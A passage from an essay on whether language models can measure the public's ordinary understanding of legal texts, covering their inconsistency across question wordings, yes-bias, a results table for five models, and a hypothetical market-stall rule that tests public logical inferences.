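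The models were very inconsistent. All nine wordings produced the same verdict in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, when tossing a coin for every answer would have produced about eight. The published counts imply that a model's answer to the plain question contradicted its own majority verdict 9% of the time, compared with 61% when the question asked whether it disagreed that the person was covered.

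The table shows results for five of the models after instruction tuning. The last column shows how closely each model fitted people's answers (R²) with the wording that suited it best.

| | "Covered", plain question (of 138) | Same verdict in at least 8 of 9 wordings (of 138) | Best R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 138 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 7B | 131 | 19 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 34 | 0.20 |
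| Llama 3.3 70B | 59 | 2 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 77 | 68 | 0.60 |

Most people thought the policy covered the claim in 84 of the scenarios. Llama 3.2 1B found coverage in all of them and Llama 3.1 8B in none, so the researchers could learn nothing from the plain question about how either model interpreted the policies.

Some of the inconsistency comes from a fixed answering habit that produces different verdicts under different wordings. A program that always answered "yes" and always chose option A would find coverage under five of the nine wordings and deny it under the other four. Llama 3.2 1B split five to four on 129 of the scenarios. GPT-4 was much more consistent, giving the same verdict under at least seven wordings in 125 scenarios, so the headline figure of 9 in 2,070 makes the best model look worse than it was.

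To compare the models with people, the researchers took the probability that a model gave to each verdict and calculated

Δ = P(covered) − P(not covered).

If a model matched the public perfectly, the share of people answering "covered" would be 0.5Δ + 0.5. In one scenario, a sculptor named Belinda had an insurance policy that covered damage from a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". She filled her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, and the tub cracked and leaked. GPT-4's Δ was 0.85, which corresponds to about 93% of people finding her covered, but only 17% did.

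This example may be unfair to GPT-4. The researchers had added an instruction for the models to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is one. People probably rejected the claim because paint isn't water, so the instruction may have focused GPT-4 on the wrong words.

GPT-4's answers predicted the majority verdict in 83% of the scenarios, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". The 83% is inflated because the researchers used the human answers to pick the best wording and the best cut-off for Δ. But polling only 30 people can also make the model look less accurate than it is. If the public were split 55 to 45, a poll of 30 would show a majority for the less popular side nearly a quarter of the time, and a model that correctly predicted the public's view would then be marked wrong.

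Purushothama and colleagues consider one error in six too many for a court. Judges using dictionaries also make errors, but the study didn't measure how many. The researchers report that Eric Martínez used decided American cases and found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions. He concluded that models can track the public's view at least as well as courts do. If he is right, a model could be too unreliable to settle a case and still be no worse than the methods judges use now.

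People answered only one version of each question, so it is also unclear how consistent they would have been across wordings. Many would struggle to say whether they disagree that John is not covered. Few judges would word a question that way, but a lawyer might try all nine wordings and report the one that favoured the client.

### The tendencies a court would want

A court would want a model to interpret the words as the public does, with the same unstated assumptions. It wouldn't want the model to favor "yes" or the first option. Some of these biases may be human-like, since survey respondents also tend to agree with statements and react to the order of options, which is why pollsters often vary the order. So a model could resemble people in a way that makes it worse at measuring what they understand.

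A simple model shows how the two can come apart. Let *r* be how strongly a model's reading of the policy favours coverage, and let *b* be its preference for the word "yes". Its leaning towards coverage is then

- *r* + *b* when the question is "Is John covered?"
- *r* − *b* when the question is "Is John not covered?"

Suppose *r* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5. The first leaning is 0.7 and the second is −0.3, so the model answers "yes" both times and contradicts itself. Averaging the two leanings removes the habit (*b*) and leaves the model's reading (*r*), 0.2. But averaging does not ensure that *r* matches the public's reading.

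A model can learn to prefer "yes" just because "yes" often follows questions of a certain form, or because raters like agreement. It can easily learn this preference without learning to interpret a phrase as the public does, which requires predicting how people would apply the phrase to a case nobody has written about, such as a bathtub full of paint.

The insurance results are consistent with this. Llama 3.1 8B gave steadier answers than Llama 3.3 70B but agreed with people much less. Instruction tuning raised the best R² of the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 0.25 to 0.52, although base models usually predict people's responses in psychology experiments slightly better than fine-tuned ones. The base model's reading may have been closer to the public's than its answers to questions could show.

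Newer models seem to have improved more in consistency than in agreement with people. Purushothama and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and two members of their team tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios with new human answers. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes in wording, but its answers still didn't correlate well with people's. Robustness also varies by model. When *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal problems in everyday or distressed language, one of three leading models was almost unaffected, while others were more sensitive.

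Consistency among models can mislead a court if it hides disagreement among people. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) counts it as an advantage that models agree with one another much more than people do. But a 60–40 split among people over what an insurance policy means is evidence that the policy is ambiguous, and courts commonly resolve ambiguity against the insurer that wrote it. A court relying on a panel of models that all gave the majority's answer would miss that split, which might decide the case.

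Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, found a similar lack of variety in a related task. They asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers, such as how many minutes a typical traffic stop should take. The models and about half of the people were asked for a reasonable number, and the other people for an ideal one. The models' answers broadly tracked people's but varied less, and tended to be more favourable to governments and corporations. They were also closer to the answers of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated. Patel and colleagues call these findings preliminary. If they also hold for ordinary meaning, a policyholder in an insurance dispute would have good reason to object to a model's reading, because the insurer is a corporation.

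Asking a model what percentage of people would find John covered, instead of whether he is, would come closer to Roberts's poll. Such forecasts would still need checking against real surveys. McAdams and Engel did this in *Asking GPT for Ordinary Meaning* for an earlier GPT model and the word "vehicle", using answers from more than 2,800 people. They found that some prompts worked much better than others. A court that ran a survey to choose a prompt for every disputed word wouldn't need the model, so it would have to rely on a prompt that had worked for other words.

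### When the public draws the wrong conclusion

Suppose a town passes this rule: "Every market stall must have a canopy and a sink, or a counter and a bin." Rosa's stall has a canopy, a counter and a bin, but no sink. An inspector fines her, and she appeals. The town's lawyer presents a survey of 100 people who were told that a stall complies with the rule and has a canopy. Of these, 80 concluded that the stall must have a sink.

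This is the ace-and-queen problem in another form. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a stall with a counter and a bin complies whether or not it has a canopy. Should the court side with the 80 people anyway?

The best argument for following the public's reading of a law is fair notice. People have to obey a law as they understand it, and most of them don't analyze its logic formally. If stallholders across the town have read a rule the same way and bought sinks because of it, the councillors who wrote it may well have read it that way too. A judge who corrects them all would replace the public's meaning with a specialist's, which the ordinary-meaning approach is supposed to prevent.

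Alternatively, the 80 people may have made no mistake and instead used pragmatic enrichment, taking each option as a complete list. That reading is plausible when someone is describing a hand of cards, but less so here, because a rule about what a stall must have normally sets a minimum. Hardly anyone would read "a counter and a bin" as forbidding a canopy.

The argument against following the survey is that it measured an inference, while the court needs to know what the rule requires. The lawyer could have described Rosa's stall and asked whether it complies. If 75 of the same 100 people said that it does, at least 55 of them must have given both answers, although the two are incompatible. Their answer about the stall is better evidence of how they understand the rule, because they reach it by applying the words directly to the facts, without an intermediate step where people are known to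 make mistakes.

The survey result may also depend on how the lawyer arranged the question. In the card experiments, fewer people made the error when the premises came in the opposite order. Rosa's fine shouldn't depend on whether a pollster mentioned the canopy before or after the rule. If the rule really is unclear, courts are traditionally reluctant to punish someone for choosing the more lenient reading.

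If most people instead said that Rosa's stall breaks the rule, the court would have a much stronger reason to uphold the fine. Their answer would be evidence of a shared reading, even if a logician found it odd. So the court should rely on the public's understanding of what the words cover, but not on the conclusions people draw from them.

The same applies when a model replaces the survey. A model that shared the fallacy could predict the 80% correctly and lead the court to fine Rosa for breaking a rule that most people think she has obeyed. A strictly logical model would get her case right, but it could fail on a rule that people do read more into than its literal meaning. A town that promises a refund "if you cancel by Friday" probably doesn't mean to pay those who cancel on Saturday. Several leading models of 2025 took "if" literally in sentences that people read as "only if".

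When a model fills in unstated assumptions, they also have to be the ones the public would make. Wang and Gilpin (2026), in *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, tested five models and found that the strong ones succeeded by imitating legal interpretation, including its implicit assumptions, rather than by reasoning formally. A model that has learned those assumptions from lawyers may read the market rule as a lawyer would rather than as a stallholder would.
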